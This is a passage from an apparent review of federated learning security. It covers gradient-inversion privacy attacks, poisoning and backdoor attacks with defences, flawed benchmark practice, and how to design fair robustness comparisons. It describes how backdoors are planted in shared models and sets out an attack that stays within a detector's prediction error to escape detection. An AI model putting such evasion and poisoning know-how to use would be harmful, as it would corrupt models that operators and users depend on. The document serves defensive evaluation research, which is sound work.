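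Such measures can also overstate how much private information an attack reveals. Du and colleagues show reconstructed images of clocks with the right outline but no readable time, and of signs whose text has disappeared. If the private information is a name on a scan, reconstructing everything except the name reveals little. The right test depends on what is private, so a reconstructed face should be tested for whether it can be recognised and a document for whether anyone can read it.

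### Missing information or a weak search?

A failed attack is reassuring only if a better search would also fail. Du and colleagues prove that once a batch has more pixel values than the model has parameters, at least one other batch produces exactly the same gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a batch of 78 images has more values than the 11.7 million parameters of a ResNet-18. The proof doesn't show that the other batch would look like real photographs, so an attacker might still be able to rule it out.

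Fan and colleagues reply that the model usually has many more parameters than the batch has pixel values, which makes a unique solution likely. They also note that earlier attacks stopped far from a good match. In one test, the gradients these attacks ended with were further from the true gradient than the gradients of visibly noisy copies of the original image. This is good evidence that the attacks searched poorly in small cases. But a batch of 64 images at 224 by 224 pixels has 9.6 million values, which makes a unique solution much less certain.

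Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, designed a test to distinguish between the two explanations. They start from random noise and move in small steps towards the client's real image. At each step, they check whether any of ten random moves of the same length would improve the gradient match more than the move towards the image. If one often does, nothing guides the search to the image. For three object detectors in normal training, a random move improved the match more at 88% to 97% of the points, and full attacks on all three failed.

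The test can rule out an attack but can't show that it will work. For two image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the real image was nearly always the best direction, but attacks still failed. Valadi and colleagues suggest that many images match these gradients about equally well. They built their attack on Geiping's method, so their results don't show how well FedLeak would work on the same networks.

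### Which networks leak

Valadi and colleagues made the attack easy by using one image, one local step and a known label. Even so, of five modern classifiers trained on full-size photographs, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the reconstruction to noise.

Small design choices greatly affected how much data leaked. Two versions of ResNet-18 differ only in whether normalisation comes before or after each convolution. With batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, only the version that normalises first leaked recognisable content. The other version became vulnerable when clients normalised with stored averages instead of the statistics of their own batch. Du and colleagues found that removing any one skip connection, which carries a layer's input past it to a later layer, made reconstruction much worse.

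Fan and colleagues' results are less favourable to defenders. FedLeak did worse on a vision transformer (15.6 dB) than on a ResNet-10 (17.7 dB), but it did better on deeper and wider ResNets, so a larger network isn't a dependable defence.

### Cheap defences

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth. Du and colleagues tested whether this also protects their data, using 100 clients and four ways of altering the gradient. Quantisation gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy. Rounding each entry to one of four values defeated the attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and lowered accuracy by at most 5%. Clipping the gradient hardly affected the attacks, even when it severely harmed the model.

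Fan and colleagues tested quantisation, noise and three defences designed against reconstruction. With these and 12 local steps, they still rated the risk as medium, meaning that an attacker could recover a small portion of the images. Guo and colleagues advise clients to use larger batches and several local steps. Both studies support this as a way to reduce the leak, but neither measure guarantees protection. Most of these tests attack one update at a time, whereas the server in a cross-silo system sees every client's update in every round. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that combine several rounds as a recent advance.

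### Is the danger practical?

On this evidence, a passive server is unlikely to recover most of the photographs behind an update if clients train a large modern network with ordinary batches and many local steps. It may still recover some, which can be serious for medical images. Valadi and colleagues exclude common medical setups from their reassuring conclusion, because the small networks and low-resolution images in those setups resemble the cases they found vulnerable. They also tested only one image per setting. Membership attacks need less detail from an update, and their scores of 0.8 to 0.9 on hospital records suggest that larger batches alone won't prevent them.

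A dishonest server that changes the model remains a separate problem. Du and colleagues think clients can easily notice such changes, and *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the parameters that clients can run before training. But Carletti and colleagues point to newer attacks whose changes are hard to detect.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the shared model weights might expose patients' data through reconstruction attacks, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tables of patient data, while nearly all the reconstruction tests above used images. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) dispute the common belief that tables are safer. They designed an attack that can verify its own reconstructions,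 because a person can see whether a reconstructed photograph is plausible but can't easily judge a row of numbers.

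## Which choices of setup change the result of a comparison?

A shared setup makes the methods in one study comparable, but their ranking may change under another setup. Multi-Krum was the best defence against untargeted attacks in the 2022 survey, yet it did worse than a plain average in the FLPoison benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. To find out which choices matter, Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning, identified six questionable practices in those papers' experiments, and retested three defences.

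| Choice | Share of the 50 papers | What it tends to flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Only very easy data (MNIST digits) | About 30% | The defence |
| IID clients | About 50% | The defence |
| FedSGD instead of FedAvg | About 40% | Untargeted attacks |
| No cross-device test | 76% | Attacks, and defences that need each client's history |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | About 40% | The defence |
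| No results for individual clients | 96% | Whichever method harms a minority |

The first figure seems too high, because only six of the 50 papers (12%) in Khan and colleagues' own list used MNIST alone.

They warn that all six choices create a false sense of security, but FedSGD and small systems often make an attack look stronger than it would be in practice. A paper that makes several of these choices could therefore overstate or understate a defence's value.

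The three retested defences were the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. In most of the tests, a fifth of the clients were malicious and used the Fang attack.

### Easy and hard data

With FedAvg and the trimmed mean, the Fang attack lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Testing only on MNIST would make the trimmed mean look more robust than it is, because the small drop in accuracy there is due mostly to the dataset.

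FedRecover also looked best on simple images. On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 64% and recovered to 72.7%. But on CIFAR-10 the repaired model stayed 19 points below the original. It stayed 11 points below on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, in which each client holds one person's handwriting.

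FLDetector found every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging any honest clients, but it missed every attacker on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues explain that different people's handwriting produces widely scattered updates, which makes a false one harder to detect. They had also slightly disturbed the images or labels in these tests to make the task harder. For undisturbed data they relied on FLDetector's original paper, so the disturbance may account for part of the failure.

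### Two ways to make non-IID data

Fang and colleagues, who designed the attack, also designed a popular way to split a dataset among clients. The experimenter forms one group of clients per class and gives each group a chosen share of that class, called the bias. With ten classes, a bias of 0.1 gives an even split, and a bias of 0.9 gives each group mostly one class. Clients in the same group still have similar data, and all clients have about the same amount of data. Under a Dirichlet split, both the mixture of classes and the amount of data vary from client to client, as they do in real federated datasets.

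The difference hardly shows until somebody attacks. These are the trimmed mean's accuracies on Fashion-MNIST:

| Split | No attack | Fang attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fang, bias 0.1 (even) | 89% | 84% |
| Fang, bias 0.9 (strong skew) | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 (milder skew) | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 (strong skew) | 86% | 59% |

The four results lie within 5 points of one another without an attack, but are spread over 25 points under attack. On the most skewed split, the choice of attack also affects accuracy. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack, which searches in every round for the largest distance the rule accepts, reduced accuracy to 51%, compared with 59% under the other attack.

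### Slow training and missing baselines

An attack's effect on MNIST accuracy can depend on the training procedure. In FedRecover's original tests, which used FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, the Fang attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues used FedAvg, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy only to 96% (they give a slightly smaller loss elsewhere). They conclude that fast training leaves the attacker too little time.

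The comparison between FedAvg and FedSGD is slightly uneven because FedAvg was tuned for accuracy, while FedSGD used settings from earlier papers. The conclusion also applies only to untargeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that most backdoors were stronger when clients took several local steps. FedSGD clients take only one per round, so testing with FedSGD may make a defence against backdoors look more effective than it is.

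FedAvg completely restored the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models in the FedRecover tests. Discarding the poisoned model and retraining without the malicious clients gave equally good results on these two easy datasets for the same amount of communication. In a harder test, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while 40 rounds of ordinary retraining, which needed as many client updates, reached about 80%. FedRecover also had to store about 200 gigabytes of old updates for a 1,000-round run on MNIST. Comparing FedRecover only with the poisoned model would make it look successful in all these cases.

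### An attack written for the defence

Khan and colleagues designed an attacker that predicts its own next update the way FLDetector does, then adds a harmful change no larger than the average honest client's prediction error.

Suppose the server predicts a gradient of 0.8, and honest clients' gradients typically differ from their predictions by 0.02. The attacker sends 0.78. The server bases its next prediction on that false value, so the attacker can subtract another 0.02 in the following round. If nothing else changed, the attacker's gradient would reach −0.2 after 50 rounds, with no step larger than the typical honest difference.

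With 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector made the following mistakes:

| Dataset | FedSGD: attackers missed | FedSGD: honest clients removed | FedAvg: attackers missed | FedAvg: honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At least some attackers escaped detection in 30 of 32 settings across all datasets, procedures and shares of attackers. On MNIST, a detector that had worked perfectly against the standard attack caught no attackers. The FEMNIST row adds little, since FLDetector had already missed every attacker there.

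These figures measure whether attackers escape detection, not how much damage they do. An update that stays within the honest clients' prediction errors may do little harm, and Khan and colleagues don't report how far accuracy fell. They do report how detection errors affect FedRecover, which needs a correct list of attackers before it can start. When the detector missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 30% of the honest clients, FedRecover reached only 67% accuracy, compared with 82% for an unattacked model.

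### Scale

To test a large system, Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with about 300,000 users as clients and 50 of them in each round. The server took a plain average of their updates. The Fang attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious, but an attacker would have to break into about 60,000 devices to reach that share. One passage in the paper says the attack had no effect below 5%, and another gives the limit as 2%.

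Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured some damage from as few as 0.01% of clients on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and shopping records. The limit therefore depends on the task. It may also depend on the server, which here used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, to apply the average. But both results suggest that a test in which 20% of clients are attackers greatly overstates the danger to a large phone system.

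### Whose accuracy?

On FEMNIST, the Fang attack lowered the global model's accuracy under the trimmed mean from 82% to 66%. Most clients ended up below 66%, so the drop in global accuracy understated the typical client's loss.

Unequal classes can hide even more. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the images from every CIFAR-10 class except one and attacked the trimmed mean again:

| Measure | Without attack | With attack |
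|---|---|---|
| Equal classes: overall accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% |
| Unequal classes: overall accuracy | 68% | 48% |
| Unequal classes: average over the ten classes | 52% | 27% |

In the system with unequal classes, the attack leaves the model fairly accurate on the large class but nearly useless for the other nine. This system still seems to withstand the attack better when judged by overall accuracy, because the large class dominates that score.

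### Backdoor tests and the attacker's schedule

Papers on backdoors vary in even more ways. *BackFed* reports that different papers use Dirichlet parameters of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and two versions of FedAvg, one of which ignores the sizes of the clients' datasets. Some attackers send a single enlarged update, some attack at fixed intervals, and others attack in every round of a long period.

The benchmark puts these attacks through one procedure. Its CIFAR-10 system has 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server samples ten per round. The attack begins after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds for a fixed pixel pattern, first when attackers send ordinary updates whenever the server samples them, then when they strike in a single round with enlarged updates:

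| Defence | Repeated attack | Single enlarged attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 23.3% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 0.0% |

Krum is the best defence in one column and nearly the worst in the other, while the trimmed mean shows the reverse pattern. Enlarged updates are easy to trim or shorten, but they also lie closer to one another than to the honest updates, so Krum may select one of them. The reversal also depends on the data, since Krum held the single attack to 0.6% on handwritten characters.

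Averaging over 30 rounds can hide a round in which a defence fails. Under the repeated attack, the backdoor's success against the robust learning rate averaged 11.3% but reached 100% in at least one round, and an attacker may need only one vulnerable version of the model. In the 2022 survey, this defence did best against backdoors and lost almost no accuracy. On FEMNIST, however, its accuracy was only 27.9% even without an attack, compared with 74.8% for the plain average, so the attack's low success there comes from a model that few operators would use.

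The distributed backdoor attack also depends heavily on when the server selects the attackers. It was designed for the case where the server selects them all in the same round, so that every piece of the trigger arrives together. With random selection, it succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, against 58.2% for a single trigger with the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST, the distributed attack succeeded 0.2% of the time and the single trigger 65.2%. When BackFed restored the original assumption, the distributed attack became stronger again.

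Two other settings had effects that papers rarely discuss. A higher server learning rate helped attackers plant a backdoor faster, but honest updates also erased it faster once the attack stopped. Neurotoxin's advantage depended on whether the malicious clients all trained on the same dataset. When their datasets differ, each malicious client avoids a different set of parameters, and their combined update spreads into the parameters that honest clients use.

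### Faulty code and unequal information

Some published results partly reflect programming errors. Most of the attack code examined in BackFed adds the trigger after the program rescales the image's pixel values, but a real attacker has to alter the image before that step. The code for A3FL, an attack that adjusts its trigger during training to suit the model, let pixels take values from −2 to 2, although valid values lay between 0 and 1. Correcting this weakened the attack significantly. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contained a faulty version of the DeepSight defence, which made DeepSight much worse at spotting false updates. Neurotoxin tested its backdoor on the same examples it had used to plant it.

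The benchmark may have errors of its own, as its designers acknowledge. It also gives Multi-Krum a large advantage by supplying it with the number of malicious updates in each round. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 83% of the false updates carrying the fixed pattern, while DeepSight, without this information, caught 10%. But on FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught 26% and DeepSight 94%. An operator who chose Multi-Krum because of the CIFAR-10 results would therefore have had the weaker detector for FEMNIST's handwriting data, even with the advantage.

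IBA, an attack that trains a small network to generate its triggers, had a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 against nearly every defence, and its lowest rate was 60.8%. But its triggers already fooled the model on up to 60% of test images before the attacker had sent any false updates. That part of its success is evasion, which no rule for combining updates can prevent.

According to the ICLR 2026 version of *BackFed*, most backdoor attacks also need so much extra training time that a server could stop them by enforcing a deadline for updates.

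The results may also change if the system has no central server. In decentralised federated learning, clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. *BackDFL* (2026) tested 13 defences in this setting and found that most, including Multi-Krum and FLAME, failed to stop backdoors from spreading, particularly in larger networks.

### Idealised against practical conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, changed many of these choices at once. They argue that research differs from practice because researchers give attackers too much power, treat all clients as alike, and report only the final attack success rate. They use their framework, TFLlib, to run the same attacks under ideal and practical conditions. Under ideal conditions, clients have IID data and equally reliable devices. Under practical conditions, data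 differ between clients, slow devices train less, and some updates are lost to poor connections. In both settings, the server samples ten of 100 clients per round and uses plain FedAvg without a defence. Between 1% and 10% of the clients are malicious.

Under ideal conditions, several backdoors succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the outcome depended on the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, only the edge-case attack remained consistently effective, while the distributed attack, model replacement and Neurotoxin did far worse. On Purchase100, a set of shopping histories, the distributed attack worked well at one share of attackers, but main-task accuracy also collapsed there, which any operator would have noticed. Several attacks still succeeded often on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles. Adding attackers did not always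 make an attack stronger, and success rates often fluctuated from round to round.

This is good evidence that a result from one dataset under ideal conditions doesn't carry over to others. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the two sets of conditions differ in several ways. Chen and colleagues also don't report the trigger patterns and scaling factors, so readers can't tell whether a weak attack was badly tuned. Their practical threat model excludes enlarged updates, which model replacement depends on, so that attack would fail almost by definition. The term "practical" is also relative, since a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 means milder skew than BackFed's 0.5, and even 1% malicious clients is ten times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for a large phone system.

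### How often does an attacker get a turn?

Chen and colleagues use two calculations to show that earlier papers let attackers take part too often. In the first, the server samples ten of 100 clients, and the attacker wants a 99% chance that at least four of them are its own. They conclude that it must control at least 71 clients. That would be right if the ten draws were independent, but the server can't pick the same client twice, so the exact number is 69. If the attacker controlled only ten clients, four or more would be sampled in fewer than 1% of rounds.

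The second calculation concerns an attack that lasts five consecutive rounds. With a 10% chance of selection per round, they put the probability at

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001 = 0.001\%$$

and call it "almost impossible". The figure is correct for one particular client. An attacker with ten clients doesn't need the same one each time, as long as the clients share their trigger and target. The chance that a round includes at least one of them is

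$$1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.67$$

and the chance that five given rounds all do is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. The attacker can also wait for a lucky run, which takes about 19 rounds on average.

Both the objection and the reply depend on the type of system. In a phone system where only one round in twenty includes an attacker, the chance that five given rounds in a row all include one is about three in ten million. In a consortium where every bank takes part in every round, a corrupt bank is present in all five, so fixed participation is an accurate description.

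### Is it wrong to assume the worst?

Many of the assumptions that Khan, Chen and their colleagues criticise have a respectable purpose. A defence is secure only if attackers cannot succeed, and they will look for the case the tester left out. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), which concerns image classifiers, argues that a test against a fixed attack is only a stand-in for the worst case. Several defences that had looked strong did much worse against attacks designed for them, as FLDetector did here.

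An attack may also not need the assumptions that make it look unrealistic. *XFED* got past eight defences without any communication between attackers, so it avoids the objection that malicious clients could hardly coordinate on a large scale. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that false data can reproduce the effect of any false gradient in a broad class of personalised systems, where each client has its own model. This weakens the objection that a real attacker can tamper with data but not with the update itself. The proof doesn't extend to a system with only one global model, so it is compatible with Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that false data did no harm in cross-silo training.

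On the other side, preparing for an attacker who doesn't exist has a cost. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks how often an attack must occur before a defence pays for itself. If a defence costs $c$ points of accuracy when nobody attacks and saves $s$ points when somebody does, the break-even share of attacks is

$$p = \frac{c}{c+s}$$

A defence that lowers accuracy by 2 points when there is no attack and preserves 18 points when there is one is worthwhile if attackers interfere with more than 10% of training runs. The paper puts this threshold at 7.1% for one method of protecting image classifiers. The calculation assumes that attacks are equally likely with and without the defence, but an observant attacker would change how often they attack depending on whether the defence is in place.

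A narrower threat model can even reverse which defence is better. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers who can only falsify labels. If clients' data differ enough, the plain average's error is within a constant factor of the lowest any rule can achieve, and robust rules, which are designed to withstand arbitrary updates, may be less accurate.

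The dispute is easier to settle if one first asks what a test is for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends choosing the method of evaluation to suit the reason for the research, and distinguishes protection against a real attacker from a measurement of the worst case. In federated learning, the common assumptions suit different questions:

| Assumptions | Question they can answer |
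|---|---|
| A tiny share of attackers, random sampling, no view of honest updates | How much damage should the operator of a large phone system expect? |
| One corrupt member, present in every round | What could a dishonest bank or hospital do to its partners? |
| An attacker who knows the defence, sees the honest updates and adapts to both | Does a claimed protection hold against everyone within its stated limits? |
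| Random noise or accidentally wrong labels | Does training survive faulty devices and careless clients? |

Results are hard to interpret when a test mixes these assumptions. An experiment in which 20% of the clients send random noise assumes an attacker who controls an implausible number of devices but has no skill. If the defence holds, a more skilled attacker might still break it, and if it fails, a phone company has learned little about its own risk.

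## How can a fair comparison be designed?

One defence may outscore another because it is better, or because the experimenter gave it more information, a more suitable learning rate or a weaker attack. A fair comparison gives every defence the same conditions, so that differences in the scores come from the defences. The procedure below combines precautions that several recent studies take separately. The order of the steps matters because an experimenter who leaves an early choice until after seeing the results can unintentionally favour one method.

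### State the threat model and the resources

The experimenter first writes down what the attacker controls and knows, and what the server has access to. In *BackFed*, for example, the attacker controls 10% of the clients, which share updates and triggers, but doesn't know the aggregation rule or anything about the other clients. The server sees every update but has no clean data. Chen and colleagues let malicious clients see one another's updates but never an honest client's. Min-Max is therefore weaker in their framework than in its original form, which can use honest clients' updates.

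A fair comparison also lists what each defence requires: clean data, a limit on the number of attackers, access to individual updates, or earlier updates from the same clients. Some systems can't meet these requirements. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) compares aggregation rules on medical data from a few hospitals. One dataset, Fed-ISIC2019, contains skin images from six centres. The study marks Krum and Multi-Krum as invalid on this dataset with two attackers, because Krum requires $2m+2<n$, where $m$ is the number of attackers and $n$ the number of clients, and $2 \times 2 + 2$ is not less than 6. A program would still produce a result for Krum, but it wouldn't measure how the rule performs within its stated limits.

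### Fix the data, the model and the training

A fair comparison should test every defence with the same division of data, starting model, malicious clients and sequence of sampled clients. Using the same seed, the number that starts a random number generator, isn't always enough. If a program draws all its random numbers from one stream, a defence that adds noise uses up extra numbers and changes which clients the server samples next. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by deriving separate streams from the experiment's seed, the round, the client and the phase of the work.

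Using the same training settings for every defence can still be unfair. *BackFed* uses a server learning rate of 0.1 for every defence that has one, although it recommends 0.4 to 0.6 based on its own tests with plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues instead lowered the learning rate for defences that converged slowly. It is fairer to select each defence's learning rate from the same list and count those trials towards its tuning budget.

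The starting model also affects the comparison. On CIFAR-10, *BackFed* first trains a model by plain averaging for 2,000 rounds, then runs each defence for 300 rounds without an attack so that training can adjust to the new rule. This saves time but does not show whether the defence could have been used to train the model from the start, so *BackFed* also trains models from scratch. On FEMNIST, accuracy without an attack was 74.8% with the plain average, 73.3% with norm clipping and 68.2% with Krum, but only 54.1% with the median and 10.2% with FoolsGold.

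### Set each defence before choosing the attack

An operator has to configure a defence before knowing which attack will come, whereas an attacker may be able to study the defence first. The test should keep that order. Suppose a defence has a loose and a strict setting, and faces one attack with very long updates and one with subtle updates:

| Setting | Accuracy, long updates | Accuracy, subtle updates | Worst case |
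|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| Strict | 78% | 55% | 55% |

If the experimenter tunes the defence separately for each attack, it scores 78% and 75%, so its worst result is 75%. An operator who must choose one setting in advance can guarantee only 55%. In general, if $A(\theta, \varphi)$ is the accuracy with defence setting $\theta$ and attack $\varphi$,

$$\max_\theta \min_\varphi A(\theta, \varphi) \le \min_\varphi \max_\theta A(\theta, \varphi)$$

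The left side is what the defender can guarantee by choosing first, and the right side is what it could guarantee by choosing second. If a benchmark tunes defences against the attacks in its final test, its results are closer to the right side.

When experimenters tune a defence without any attack, the most accurate setting will often be the one that does least, such as a trimmed mean that trims nothing. They therefore need to fix a rule in advance, for example to choose the strictest setting that lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. Alternatively, they can tune the defence against practice attacks that don't appear in the final test.

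A defence's parameter for the number of attackers should come from the threat model. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), which concerns intrusion detection in oilfield networks, has ten sites, of which two or three attack. It configures the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum to tolerate up to three attackers in every scenario, including runs with none. The trimmed mean then discards six of the ten values for each parameter even when every site is honest, so the results include the loss in performance from discarding honest values.

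### Tune every attack against every defence

The attacker chooses an attack after the defender has chosen a defence, so the experimenter tunes each attack separately against each defence, with the same number of trials for every pair. Zhang and colleagues and *BackFed* mostly use the settings from each method's original paper. This treats all methods alike, but those settings were chosen for different data and models, and some may suit the new conditions better than others.

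The same number of trials searches a method with few parameters more thoroughly than one with many. Twenty trials can cover 20 values of a single parameter, but a grid over four parameters with just two values each needs 16. Trials also differ in computing time. In Zhang and colleagues' timing test, the Fang attack took 97 times as long as normal training because it repeatedly simulates Krum. A report should therefore give the number of trials and the time they took, and show how the best result changed as the trials went on. If the attack was still getting stronger at the twentieth trial, the defence's score is probably too high.

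Each defence should face at least one adaptive attack, meaning one designed around how that defence works. For example, Khan and colleagues wrote an attack that follows FLDetector's own predictions, which parameter tuning alone would not have produced. The effort put into adaptive attacks is hard to equalise because it depends on the experimenter's ingenuity, and people who have just designed a defence have little incentive to break it. They can at least describe the attacks they tried, including those that failed.

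Every defence also needs a run without an attack, to show how much it harms normal training. *BackFed* measures how many honest updates each detector discards in rounds without attackers. On FEMNIST, FLAME discarded 39.3% of them but reached 72.6% accuracy, while BackdoorIndicator discarded 99.1% and reached 61.3%. Multi-Krum discarded none, but only because the input it receives from the benchmark indicates when no updates are malicious.

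### Report results on fresh seeds

The experimenter should discard the tuning scores and rerun the chosen settings with new seeds. Suppose 20 settings of an attack are equally strong, and the measured damage varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the 20 will look about 3.7 points stronger than it is, by luck. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) acknowledges a mild bias of this kind, because it selected configurations using seed 42 and then tested them on three seeds.

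Repeats can disagree even when most results are stable. In *LiBRA*, three of 108 combinations had repeats more than 5 points apart, all with pixel triggers on CIFAR-10. For one defence, backdoor success settled near 20% in one repeat and near 10% in the other two. A study with a single seed could have reported either figure, and readers could not have known that the result varied between repeats.

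If all defences use the same seeds, the experimenter can compare them pair by pair. Suppose one defence reaches accuracies of 70%, 74%, 66%, 72% and 68%, and another reaches 67%, 69%, 65%, 68% and 66% on the same seeds. The differences $d_s$ are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 points, with a mean $\bar d$ of 3 and a standard deviation $s_d$ of 1.58. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm 2.776\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{5}} = 3 \pm 1.96$$

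*Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026), which studies training without attackers, uses this formula but notes that it assumes the differences are roughly normally distributed. The paper also notes that the interval doesn't cover the uncertainty from using one particular test set if the seeds change only the starting model and the allocation of data to clients.

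Five seeds are also too few for some statistical tests. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) compared its defence with the plain average and the trimmed mean on five seeds. In all four comparisons, the Wilcoxon test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, gave a p-value of 0.0625. That is the lowest value possible with five pairs, because if the methods performed equally well, all five differences would have the same sign with a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5$. A t-test on one of these comparisons gave 0.0022, but it relies on the differences being normally distributed. With six seeds, the lowest possible Wilcoxon p-value is 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

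Large benchmarks also make many comparisons at once. If an experimenter compares five defences with the plain average under five conditions on four combinations of dataset and split, that is 100 comparisons. About five would appear significant at the 5% level even if no defence made any difference. The experimenter can correct for this, or name the few comparisons that matter before starting.

### What the procedure costs

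For example, a comparison could use four attacks plus a no-attack condition, five defences plus plain averaging, five seeds, two datasets and two ways of dividing the data. Each tuning search would run 20 trials.

| Purpose | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reported results | 5 conditions × 6 rules × 5 seeds × 4 settings | 600 |
| Tuning the attacks | 4 attacks × 6 rules × 4 settings × 20 trials | 1,920 |
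| Tuning the defences | 5 defences × 4 settings × 20 trials | 400 |
| Total | | 2,920 |

Tuning takes up nearly four fifths of the work. The aircraft-engine study ran 24 combinations in about 41 minutes per seed on one ordinary machine. At that speed, 2,920 runs would take about three and a half days. If each run took an hour, all 2,920 would take four months on one machine.

Even with one seed each and no tuning, FLPoison's 2,040 combinations would need 70% as many runs as this design. Limited computing time forces a choice between testing many methods and testing a few properly. Cutting seeds saves little here, since a sixth seed adds only 120 runs. Shortening the training runs in early trials would save more, as long as the strongest candidates then get full-length runs.

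### Averages and worst cases

The choice of score can change the winner even when nobody disputes the measurements. These are invented accuracies under three attacks:

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 58% | 57% | 56% | 57% | 56% |

Defence A has the better average, but an attacker who can choose will use the third attack, and against that attack B is far better. The average also depends on how many similar attacks the experimenter includes. If the third attack is included twice in slightly different forms, as Min-Max and Min-Sum arguably are in FLPoison, A's average falls to 50% while B's stays at about 57%. Adding a duplicate doesn't change the worst case. However, the worst case can depend on a single unlucky result, so it should be measured over several seeds and reported alongside the full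 table.

Zhang and colleagues score a defence against backdoors by adding the share of accuracy that survives the attack to one minus the attack success rate. Very different defences can get the same score, and the result depends on which attack-free accuracy is used as the baseline. On FEMNIST in *BackFed*, a fixed-pattern backdoor succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the robust learning rate, but that defence's accuracy without an attack was 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. If the attack left accuracy unchanged, the defence would score about 2.00, the maximum, using its own baseline and 1.37 using that of plain averaging. It is safer to report accuracy and attack success separately, or to set a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy and compare attack success only among the defences that meet it.

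### Scores over time

Chen and colleagues average attack success and main-task accuracy over the last tenth of training, instead of using only the final round, and report how much each fluctuates. A backdoor whose success rate alternates between 0% and 100% has the same average as one that stays at 50%, but its measured fluctuation is 50 points instead of zero. For untargeted attacks, they average each round's loss of accuracy compared with normal training.

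They call this measure a variance, but their formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation. The printed formula for the mean also includes one round too many. With 500 rounds, it sums the results of rounds 450 to 500, which is 51 rounds, but divides by 50, so an attack that always succeeded would score 102%. Their code may not have this error.

Measuring how much results vary between rounds of one run is no substitute for repeating the run with different seeds. The model changes little from one round to the next, so a backdoor can work steadily throughout one run and fail completely with another seed.

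How long a backdoor lasts after the attack may also matter. *BackFed* counts how many rounds a backdoor stays above 50% success once the attackers stop. With a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more often against the trimmed mean than against the plain average, but the backdoor lasted only 20 rounds afterwards, compared with 263 under the plain average. Fast recovery could benefit a system that trains continuously, but not one that releases its model as soon as training ends.

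In some systems, it also matters whether the server accepts each client's update. Two versions of the defence in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* accepted every malicious update but kept accuracy high by giving those updates little weight. This protects the model, but it would be a failure in a system that pays clients for each accepted update.

### Accuracy for each client

A global score can hide poor performance for a client, so the experimenter should also test the model on each honest client's own data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* ranks rules by balanced accuracy at the worst-off honest hospital. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each diagnosis, so common diagnoses don't dominate. On the skin images with one attacker, the worst-off hospital scored 42.7% under the trimmed mean, 41.2% under Multi-Krum and 17.9% under Krum. Krum scored only 18.2% even without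 an attack, so its low score was due to the rule itself.

Such scores can be based on very few images, so the study counts a diagnosis only if the hospital has at least five test images of it. Raising the minimum to ten changed these results by at most 0.1 points.

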